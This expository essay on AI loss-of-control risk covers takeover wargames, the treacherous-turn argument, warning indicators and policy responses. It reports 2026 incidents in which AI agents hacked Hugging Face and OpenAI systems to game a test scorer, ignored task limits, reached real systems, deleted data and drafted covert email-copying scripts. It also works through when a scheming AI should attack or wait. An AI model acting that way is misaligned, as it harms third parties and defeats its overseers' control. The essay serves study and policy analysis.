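A superintelligence might manage with much less hardware, but the game didn't test that. Researchers could study this by compressing today's best models until they fit on ordinary computers and measuring how much ability they lose. The results would be better evidence than another game with the same assumption, though they wouldn't settle what a superintelligence could do.

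### Could language models play instead?

Software can play the hundreds of four-hour games that people can't. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which language models play all the roles and act as umpire. It can simulate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more.

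They also used it to simulate a dispute between two invented countries over a province. They told each country's leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to put national interests first even if that meant war (a hawk), and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities. A result of 14 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of roughly 50 to 85 per cent. With 2,000 runs the margin of error would shrink to about two percentage points, but the result would still describe how one model behaves under one set of instructions. The comparison between hawks and doves is more useful because it shows which change in the set-up affects the outcome.

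*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely AI models play like people. In the exercise, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, faced a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the President on how a naval force should respond to a large group of Chinese militia boats, and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams of six players in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

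Of the game's 21 actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled people less. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although personality clearly mattered in Hogan and Brennen's game. When the researchers added the President's priorities to the instructions, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

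These models are now very old, but studies of newer ones haven't settled whether machines are more warlike than people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google play opposing sides in nuclear crises. According to HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study*, they played 18 games against one another and three against copies of themselves, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21. Payne's paper says earlier research found models significantly more aggressive than experts. If this refers to the study by Lamparth and colleagues, their results were more mixed, since all three of their models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon. In the Taiwan crisis game in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*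 (2024), the humans kept escalating while the AI advisers tried to limit the confrontation.

The result also depends on the choice of model. Payne and a colleague had earlier analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous, and Anthropic's adapted. Payne found similar styles in the nuclear crises. A thousand runs with one company's model could therefore give a precise answer that a thousand runs with another's would contradict.

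AI players allow many repeated runs, but they don't remove the central difficulty of these exercises. A model playing a superintelligence can't come up with plans beyond its own ability, and neither can a person. The model has probably also been trained on many stories about AI takeovers and may repeat their plots. Models would be most useful for trying many versions of a scenario to find the ones worth running with human players. People and models can also play together. In Smith and VanderVeen's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, human participants play alongside or against simulated characters in games that the CIA designed with In-Q-Tel, the organisation behind the program.

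### Warnings from earlier war games

In 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet played out their planned attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. American bombers sank a Japanese carrier in the game, and the umpires brought it back. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as a sign of overconfidence, because the hit came from a very lucky dice roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the real failure came when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on the island. The planners didn't even order more searches in the area. A few weeks later American carriers did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost four carriers.

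Parson cites a harsher account, in which officers rigged the games to mislead their superiors into approving the attack. The accounts differ about motives, but in both the game failed to improve the plan.

The US Navy learned from its own games slowly, but in time for the war. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands along the way. Supporters of a direct dash from Pearl Harbor still prevailed until the mid-1930s. During the war, the United States advanced through several of those island groups.

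Both games were right about something specific that planners could have acted on, a possible ambush and a need for bases. Games have been less accurate about numbers, even when they have helped planners. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* judges that wargaming had an enormous and mostly positive effect on the 1991 Gulf War, yet the games indicated more than 20 times as many coalition casualties as there were.

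Before Midway, Japanese planners ignored a threat that came up in their war game because it didn't fit their plan. Organisers who already expect AI to be dangerous may be more inclined to overlook the opposite kind of result, such as a game in which people win easily or the AIs decline to build their successors. Midway doesn't show that games usually foresee disasters, since people remember the warnings that came true and nobody has counted the ambushes that occurred in war games but never in reality.

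### A better test

A better test of whether a single AI could win would change the main premises on purpose. Organisers could vary four of them: whether the AI needs a few computers or a data centre, whether the shutdown takes hours or months, whether other AIs stay on, and whether the rogue is as good as a human expert or far better. That makes 2⁴ = 16 versions. Playing each five times would take 80 games, and with 12 players and four hours per game:

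80 × 12 × 4 = 3,840 hours of players' time

That is less than three times as long as RAND's players spent on its first 52 sessions, so it would take a lot of time but not an unreasonable amount. For each premise, the organisers could compare the 40 games in which it was true with the 40 in which it was false. If people won about half the games overall, each estimated difference in win rates would be accurate to within about 22 percentage points. That is enough to detect a premise that reverses the result, but not one that shifts it only slightly.

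The people who pay for the games shouldn't judge them. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends having an independent board review the assumptions, the play and the umpires' decisions, and allowing sponsors to play only the opponent. In these exercises, organisers who fear AI would play the AI, and sceptics could play the humans. Several judges could rate each move separately, without knowing which result the organisers expected. If one judge gave a plan a 10 per cent chance of working and another gave it 80 per cent, readers should see both figures, because the disagreement would be more informative than the average.

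The games should also have only one purpose. War on the Rocks lists six design rules broken by the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a major American military exercise. One rule is never to combine a discussion game, an experiment and a real exercise, because there will be too many variables to analyse any of them properly. An event meant to train officials, raise awareness of AI risk and find out who would win has much the same problem.

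Before the first game, the organisers should publish the rules and their predictions. Afterwards they should publish the moves and rulings from every game, including uneventful ones, with players' names removed. They should also keep playing after a shutdown, instead of only discussing what a hidden AI would do. One team could play the AI and have to say where it gets each chip and dollar, while another team searches for it and the judges decide what the searchers would notice.

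## Would a dangerous AI give warning first?

People start searching for a rogue AI only when they suspect there is one. They might catch it in a lie or a clumsy escape attempt while they can still switch it off, or they might notice nothing until an attack has already succeeded.

### Why it might stay quiet

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the classic argument for expecting no warning. A misaligned AI that understands its situation knows that its developers will retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaves. While it is weak, its best plan is to behave as they want. It misbehaves only once it is too strong for them to stop, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

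Developers could keep an AI in an isolated environment and release it only if it behaves well, but this test can't distinguish a friendly AI from a hostile one because both would behave well there. Bostrom adds that a good safety record could mislead people. If self-driving cars crash less often as they become smarter, people may conclude that smarter systems are safer, and this may stay true until a system is smart enough to plan against humans.

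Testing can therefore make AI safer on average without removing the models that are best at hiding their misalignment. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Eighty are safe, 15 are misaligned and bad at hiding it, and five are misaligned and good at hiding it. The tests catch 14 of the 15 and none of the five. Of the 86 models that pass, six are misaligned, so the misaligned share has fallen from 20 per cent to 7, but five of those six will show no sign of misalignment until they act.

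The Institute for Security and Technology cites experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively, and safety training then failed to remove the deception. The safety training sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide their behaviour better. The experiments show that deception can be hard to remove, but they provide little evidence of how often it arises by accident, because the researchers planted it deliberately.

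### Why failures might come first

To carry out a treacherous turn, an AI has to know when people are testing it, keep pretending to be aligned for months, and judge correctly when it can win. It may acquire bad goals before it has all these skills, in which case it will lie unconvincingly or attack when it has no chance of winning.

How long this clumsy stage lasts depends on the speed of progress. Suppose an AI has to become ten times as capable to go from its first unconvincing lies to lies that reliably deceive people. Its capability would have to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10). At one doubling every four months, people would have about 13 months to notice the lies, but at one doubling a week they would have about 23 days.

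Even a skilled schemer may decide not to wait. Let *a* be its chance of winning now, *b* its chance of winning later, and *s* the chance that nobody exposes or replaces it in the meantime. If it cares only about winning, it should wait when

*s* × *b* > *a*

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding if it attacks now and a 40 per cent chance if it attacks in a year. If it has an even chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 20 per cent chance overall, so it stays quiet. But if its developer replaces models so often that it has only a 3 per cent chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 1.2 per cent chance, and it does better to attack now. Frequent replacement could therefore lead to more early attempts that are very likely to fail, unless the AI expects its successor to share its goals.

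### Turning without having planned to

An AI might also turn against its instructions without having plotted to. A lawyer may work hard and sincerely for years, then realise during a long illness that she never wanted the career. Until then, she had no doubts to hide from her firm. Similarly, an AI might reach a new conclusion about its values after thinking for longer than it did in any test, or after meeting a situation unlike anything in its training.

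An AI might become hostile only after it has been in use for some time. A developer that searched its reasoning for secret plans before then would find none, because none would exist yet. Longer tests would help, but the AI will probably work for longer in real use than in any test. But an AI that has only just become hostile won't have sabotaged the monitoring or arranged a hiding place, so its first hostile act may well be clumsy enough for people to notice and stop.

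### One instance or every copy

If instances go rogue one at a time, people should expect many failures before a success. Suppose each lone instance that tries to escape and cause a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. On average, 99 attempts will fail before the first one succeeds. Even if people notice only one failure in ten, the chance that they notice at least one before the first success is:

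(0.99 × 0.1) ÷ (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

If every copy of an AI turns against humans at once, there is only one attempt. If that attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, there is a 40 per cent chance that the first sign of danger is the disaster itself. The copies would need a common cause to act together, which could be a hidden plan or a piece of news that reaches them all.

If many copies of a model are hiding the same plan, any one of them could reveal it. With a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping on a given day, the chance that none slips in a week is about one in 1,100. A treacherous turn by a widely used model therefore requires near-perfect secrecy from its copies, or people who don't recognise a slip. A model that runs only inside its developer's laboratory has fewer copies that could slip and fewer outsiders watching.

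### Signs to look for

In its February 2026 report, the Institute for Security and Technology adapts a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, which are things an enemy would probably do before attacking. They call evidence that one of these things is happening an indication. The report proposes seven indicators for loss of control.

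| Indicator | Meaning | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Gaps or contradictions in the written reasoning, and invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily the target can be influenced |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
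| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, or a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, tools or help beyond what people allowed | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training | Good results in training and harmful methods in new situations |
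| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | Changes to the model that nobody recorded |

The Institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 they also appear in isolated cases in real use. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work.

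The method worked for armies because an army has to move troops and fuel before it attacks, and photographs can show those movements. A waiting AI may not need to move anything before it acts. Scheming and deception are also the indicators a capable AI would be best at suppressing. Resource acquisition is harder to hide because it leaves traces on other people's computers, where the AI may not control the records.

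Observers can also agree on what an AI did but disagree about what it means. One of the Institute's examples is the coding assistant that wiped a company's live database. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. The Institute counts this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. A simpler explanation is that the assistant produced whatever looked most like a finished job, which would be worrying for different reasons.

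### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best-documented test of these ideas. OpenAI published a technical report on it. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the 898 exercises, an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. Some exercises turned out to be impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents later discussed with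 one another came from that group.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each of them to work alone. On 8 July one agent, stuck on an impossible exercise, left a request for help in a shared software store. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

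Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several places.

The two reports differ about the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They hoped files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

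METR had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
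| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR did find one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher.

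### When people noticed

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same software store since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to an alert in June. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
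|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and used an earlier message board | An internal team observed some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software store | After an alert, on-call staff decided that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
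| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of some of OpenAI's own computers | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and began to contain them |

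OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it had received the first alert about them 23 days earlier. The responders in June had found the message board, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

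### Other incidents of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test on 28 July. It stopped the test and isolated the machines within an hour, according to the Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. AI agents had taken forbidden actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support its request, but the project's human maintainer refused. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and it found no real-world harm. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions the Institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

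Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that it had connected to the internet by mistake. An early version of its model Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then got into an outside system and read someone's personal information. Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real one with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

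On 9 October Anthropic described further cases. In one, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, a model worked around restrictions to reach data it wasn't supposed to see. The company said the effects were minimal. But Eurasia Review notes that several of these cases happened in ordinary use, which means badly arranged tests can't explain all of them.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone with no right to see it. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. This is perhaps the closest of these incidents to an AI that turns without having planned to, since nothing in the agent's task seems to have called for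 the scripts.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reports of such events, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count probably depends on how many people use agents and how readily they report problems, as well as on how the agents behave.

### Loss of control or a badly run test?

Stuart Russell, who counts the Hugging Face incident as a loss of control, points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He warns that similar events could easily happen in financial markets, the Hindustan Times reports. But in his account, the agents had an ordinary motive. OpenAI asked them to do well in an exam, and they went to steal information that would help.

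Those who play the incident down accept the same facts but see software pursuing a badly limited objective in a faulty test. Social Europe argued much the same when it denied that the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that its agents can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software its customers use.

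Both sides therefore largely agree about what the agents were trying to do but disagree about what to call it. The Eurasia Review article offers a useful standard that ignores intentions. Control of an operation has failed if the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in the time available. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, because it didn't know what they were doing until after Hugging Face had shut them out. The UK's AI Security Institute seems to have kept control of its test, because it intervened within an hour of noticing a problem. Neither case was an irreversible loss of control.

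The faulty tests are a weaker excuse than they appear, because developers will keep making such mistakes and a dangerous AI would also benefit from them. But OpenAI's hundredfold difference matters for estimating how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the July rate came from a test with most of the safeguards removed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels don't settle the argument either, because they depend on where a behaviour occurs and work badly when it spreads. The incident began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it involved deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and it harmed a real company, which suggests something closer to level 4.

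### What the agents could do, and what they wanted

The July agents were very capable hackers. They found previously unknown weaknesses, divided their work, and achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. They were also often inept. They raised false alarms, accidentally impersonated one another, and once gave their peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

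The agents also depended completely on OpenAI's hardware. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended them unexpectedly. An AI that had made itself hard to switch off would not have lost its main coordinators this way.

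Nothing METR found suggests that the agents wanted lasting power. None of the reasons in its classification concerns their own survival or control over people. Many agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their own score, because the results might help the others, and they asked each other to accept "permadeath". The agents were much more interested in fooling automatic checks than in hiding from humans. The accounts of the other 2026 incidents don't describe a bid for lasting power either.

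They did, however, acquire passwords, computers and administrator rights to get a better test score, and two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in such resources. This is a limited but real example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. In a similar case, Alibaba's ROME agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, which its researchers noted in December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Neither case shows that an AI would keep gathering resources after its task was over.

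The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. METR received about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, and most were so long that it had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied but couldn't rule that out. METR also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A capable schemer wouldn't write its plans where people could read them, so the agents' frankness is evidence about these agents but says little about an AI that had learned to hide its plans.

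The incidents of 2026 therefore support the view that clumsy misbehaviour comes first, and they involved systems well short of superintelligence. They can't refute Bostrom's argument because, if he is right, a capable schemer would not appear among such incidents. Developers may respond by training models until the visible cheating stops, but they would then have to find out whether they had removed the tendency to cheat or only the signs of it.

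The intrusion also casts doubt on the hope that individual instances will fail separately. Only 6 per cent of the agents found the message board, assuming OpenAI launched 20,000. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One agent with a problem it couldn't solve had in effect recruited hundreds of others, and copies that had seemed independent behaved almost as one group once they could communicate.

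None of the agents raised the alarm, and METR's search found only three to six that considered telling a human. A report from a loyal copy about a disloyal one would be among the best early warnings people could get. In July, people instead had to rely on a security alert, an overloaded server and a victim that noticed the break-in itself.

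## What do institutions do after a warning?

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and OpenAI eventually traced them, but no government or rival company had to change anything as a result. Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws while others, including far deadlier ones, barely change the rules.

### How a shock becomes a law

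In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three mostly independent streams, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out. The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that people have already worked out. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and what mood politicians think the public is in. Now and then the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, when somebody who has been waiting with a proposal can attach it to a problem while politicians are willing to listen.

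A disaster can open a window for new policy by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. Kingdon called this a focusing event, and he used the term loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed it to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of possible harm. They must also affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of them at almost the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

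Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, doubts his earlier assumption that an event's causes are fairly clear when it happens at a definite time and place. A large disaster becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. Countries drew different conclusions from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, for example. Birkland thinks a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but cannot create a policy by itself.

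In practice, a shock changes the law when people broadly agree on its cause, a proposal is ready, and someone with influence pushes it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side promotes its own account of the problem.

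Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that some groups try to widen the debate after a disaster while others try to contain it. Opponents of a new law may only need to delay it until the alarm fades and people start to think about the cost.

Suppose each of the three conditions holds half the time, independently of the others. One shock in eight then leads to a law, and five shocks have a 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49 per cent, chance of producing at least one. But if the same condition is missing every time, for example because nobody has drafted a workable bill, five shocks achieve no more than one would. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows opened after several events rather than a single one, as people gained experience of the problem. That is mildly encouraging for AI, which has produced many small incidents, provided that someone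 uses the time between them to prepare.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In the early 1960s thousands of babies, most of them in Europe, were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken a new sedative called thalidomide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it. Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill in Congress to tighten drug regulation and control prices, but he later said it had been losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to the drug's effects.

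Americans then learned that the company seeking approval had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials. About 20,000 patients had received them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and the United States had 17 known cases of deformed babies. Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously, and it was law by October. According to the FDA, the tragedy had focused public attention on legislation that was already pending.

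All three conditions held. One substance caused a distinctive injury, which left little room to dispute the cause. The bill already existed, and its sponsor knew how to use the news.

The law didn't fit the disaster very closely, though. As the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains, companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The law mainly added a requirement for substantial evidence that the drug worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing safety rules had kept it off the American market. Kefauver's price controls, which had even less to do with birth defects, didn't make it into the final law.

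So the measures that passed after the disaster were the ones already prepared. This should lower expectations for an AI law passed in a hurry. After a cyberattack by a rogue AI, Congress might pass whichever AI bill was furthest along, even if it was about jobs or children's chatbots.

### COVID-19 and risky virus research

COVID-19 did far more harm than thalidomide and got far more attention, but harm is the only part of Birkland's definition that it clearly meets. The pandemic took weeks to reach the United States, it affected the whole world rather than one place, and officials knew of it before the public did.

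Congress still acted fast. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven laws by the third quarter of 2020, including a two-trillion-dollar relief package. These laws paid for tests, supported businesses and made existing programmes more flexible, but none was meant to prevent the next pandemic. When small firms complained about the conditions attached to their loans, Congress changed them. Lawmakers were therefore able to learn, but mainly about how to distribute money. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that remote working made it harder for members to exchange ideas about deeper changes. Their study ends in 2020, when it was too early to expect major reform. Later, though, a plan to spend 30 billion dollars on preparing for pandemics was dropped from President Biden's main spending bill, and only much smaller sums remained.

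The clearest test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. Some experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, and after 2020 scientists argued bitterly about whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory or from animals. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. The United States seemed inclined to stop funding it by then, but countries were hardly coordinating, and the subject had become more partisan than before the pandemic.

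| Question before lawmakers | Was the cause agreed? | Was a proposal ready? | Who pushed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety, 1962 | Yes | Yes, a bill already in Congress | The bill's sponsor and an alarmed public | A unanimous law |
| Economic relief, 2020 | Yes | Yes, programmes that Congress could expand | Businesses, hospitals and voters | Trillions of dollars within weeks |
| Risky virus research, after 2020 | No | Yes, but experts disagreed about it | Mostly specialists | Little change by 2025 |

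The second and third questions arose from the same disaster, so the number of deaths can't explain why only one led to action.

### Would a warning shot change much?

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats the virus research as a rehearsal for AI. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues roughly as follows:

1. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so it was about as loud a warning as anyone could ask for.
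2. Stopping the riskiest virus research should have been easy. Few scientists want to do it, there is little money in it, and governments often pay for it themselves.
3. Governments did almost nothing about it anyway.
4. AI is much harder, because enormous commercial interests want to go faster and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
5. So we shouldn't expect governments to respond well to a warning shot from AI.

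Anyone who disagrees, he writes, has to explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

The weak point is the step from 4 to 5, which assumes that a government able to solve hard problems must also solve easy ones. One reader replied that governments are large and uneven, and may bungle an easy problem but later handle a harder one well. Readers on a second forum listed cases Soares had left out. Governments rebuilt aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They prepared for the Y2K computer bug before it did any damage, and the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War.

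These examples are less useful for thinking about AI than they seem. Nobody made money from the Y2K bug. Another reader recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, which covers human cloning and, to a large extent, chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because many countries wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop them spreading and protected many of the countries that might have built them, whereas the most powerful countries today are racing to develop AI.

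A defender of Soares answered that his argument doesn't require governments to be hopeless. He thinks controlling AI is harder than anything a government has yet achieved, so past successes at easier tasks can't reassure him. That position is consistent, but it relies very little on the pandemic. Someone who thinks AI is only about as hard to control as nuclear proliferation can accept everything Soares says about COVID-19 and still expect a useful response.

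COVID-19 is also a poor match for some AI disasters. Nobody could prove where the virus came from, whereas OpenAI published a report confirming that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The comparison would be much closer for an AI-designed virus.

A more modest reply is that even if the law stays the same, a warning might change what AI companies do and give safety researchers a couple more years. In 2022 one reader pointed to a prediction market that put the chance at 7 per cent that, by 2028, a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the danger more seriously. That estimate was probably too low, judging by how AI companies' employees reacted in 2026.

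People who already doubt the danger may be harder to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of sceptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.10 per cent. They expected to raise it only to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than 10 billion dollars of damage. That is a rise of only 0.15 percentage points, but it multiplies their odds by about 2.5. The same factor would take someone who starts at 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. A warning shot may therefore widen the gap between sceptics and people who were already worried, whose estimates would rise by more percentage points.

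### What followed the incidents of 2026

AI was unpopular in the United States before the summer's incidents. Only 26 per cent of voters viewed it positively in an NBC News poll described in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), and several AI chief executives privately feared that a movement to ban AI would gain strength before the 2028 election.

In July, after the first reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people then discovered that AI researchers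 routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Hinton had given similar odds for years, and the resignation of OpenAI's then chief scientist in 2024 had caused far less alarm. It probably mattered that Coxon's readers had just heard about a real break-in.

Companies and governments responded too, mostly in September.

| When | Who | What they did | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | Nothing. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August |
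| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreed pace for the industry, and global cooperation | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised only the first, and either could withdraw |
| September | OpenAI | Paused more work on its most capable models and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI decides when it has enough safeguards to resume |
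| September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies | It can demand evidence by law, but an investigation sets no general rule |
| September | The White House and six technology companies | Signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing. The accord is voluntary |
| September | The United States and China | Agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents | Each government's interest in keeping it open |

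OpenAI's two pauses illustrate that a temporary measure may resolve little. About three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped work again. The second pause has a condition, which the first apparently lacked, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is the only item in the table with legal force, and it may not be a response to the break-in. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. Tom's Hardware describes the accord as a promise by the AI companies to "self-police", which the White House preferred to regulation.

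The binding rules predate the break-in at Hugging Face. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and gave the European Commission powers to enforce this from August 2026. An EU law that postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses came into force on 27 July, two weeks after Hugging Face cut off the intruders.

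People could therefore abandon all the commitments they made after the warning, and legislators had written the binding rules before it. This is roughly what Kingdon's account would predict when the problem is vivid but political opposition to a new law is strong.

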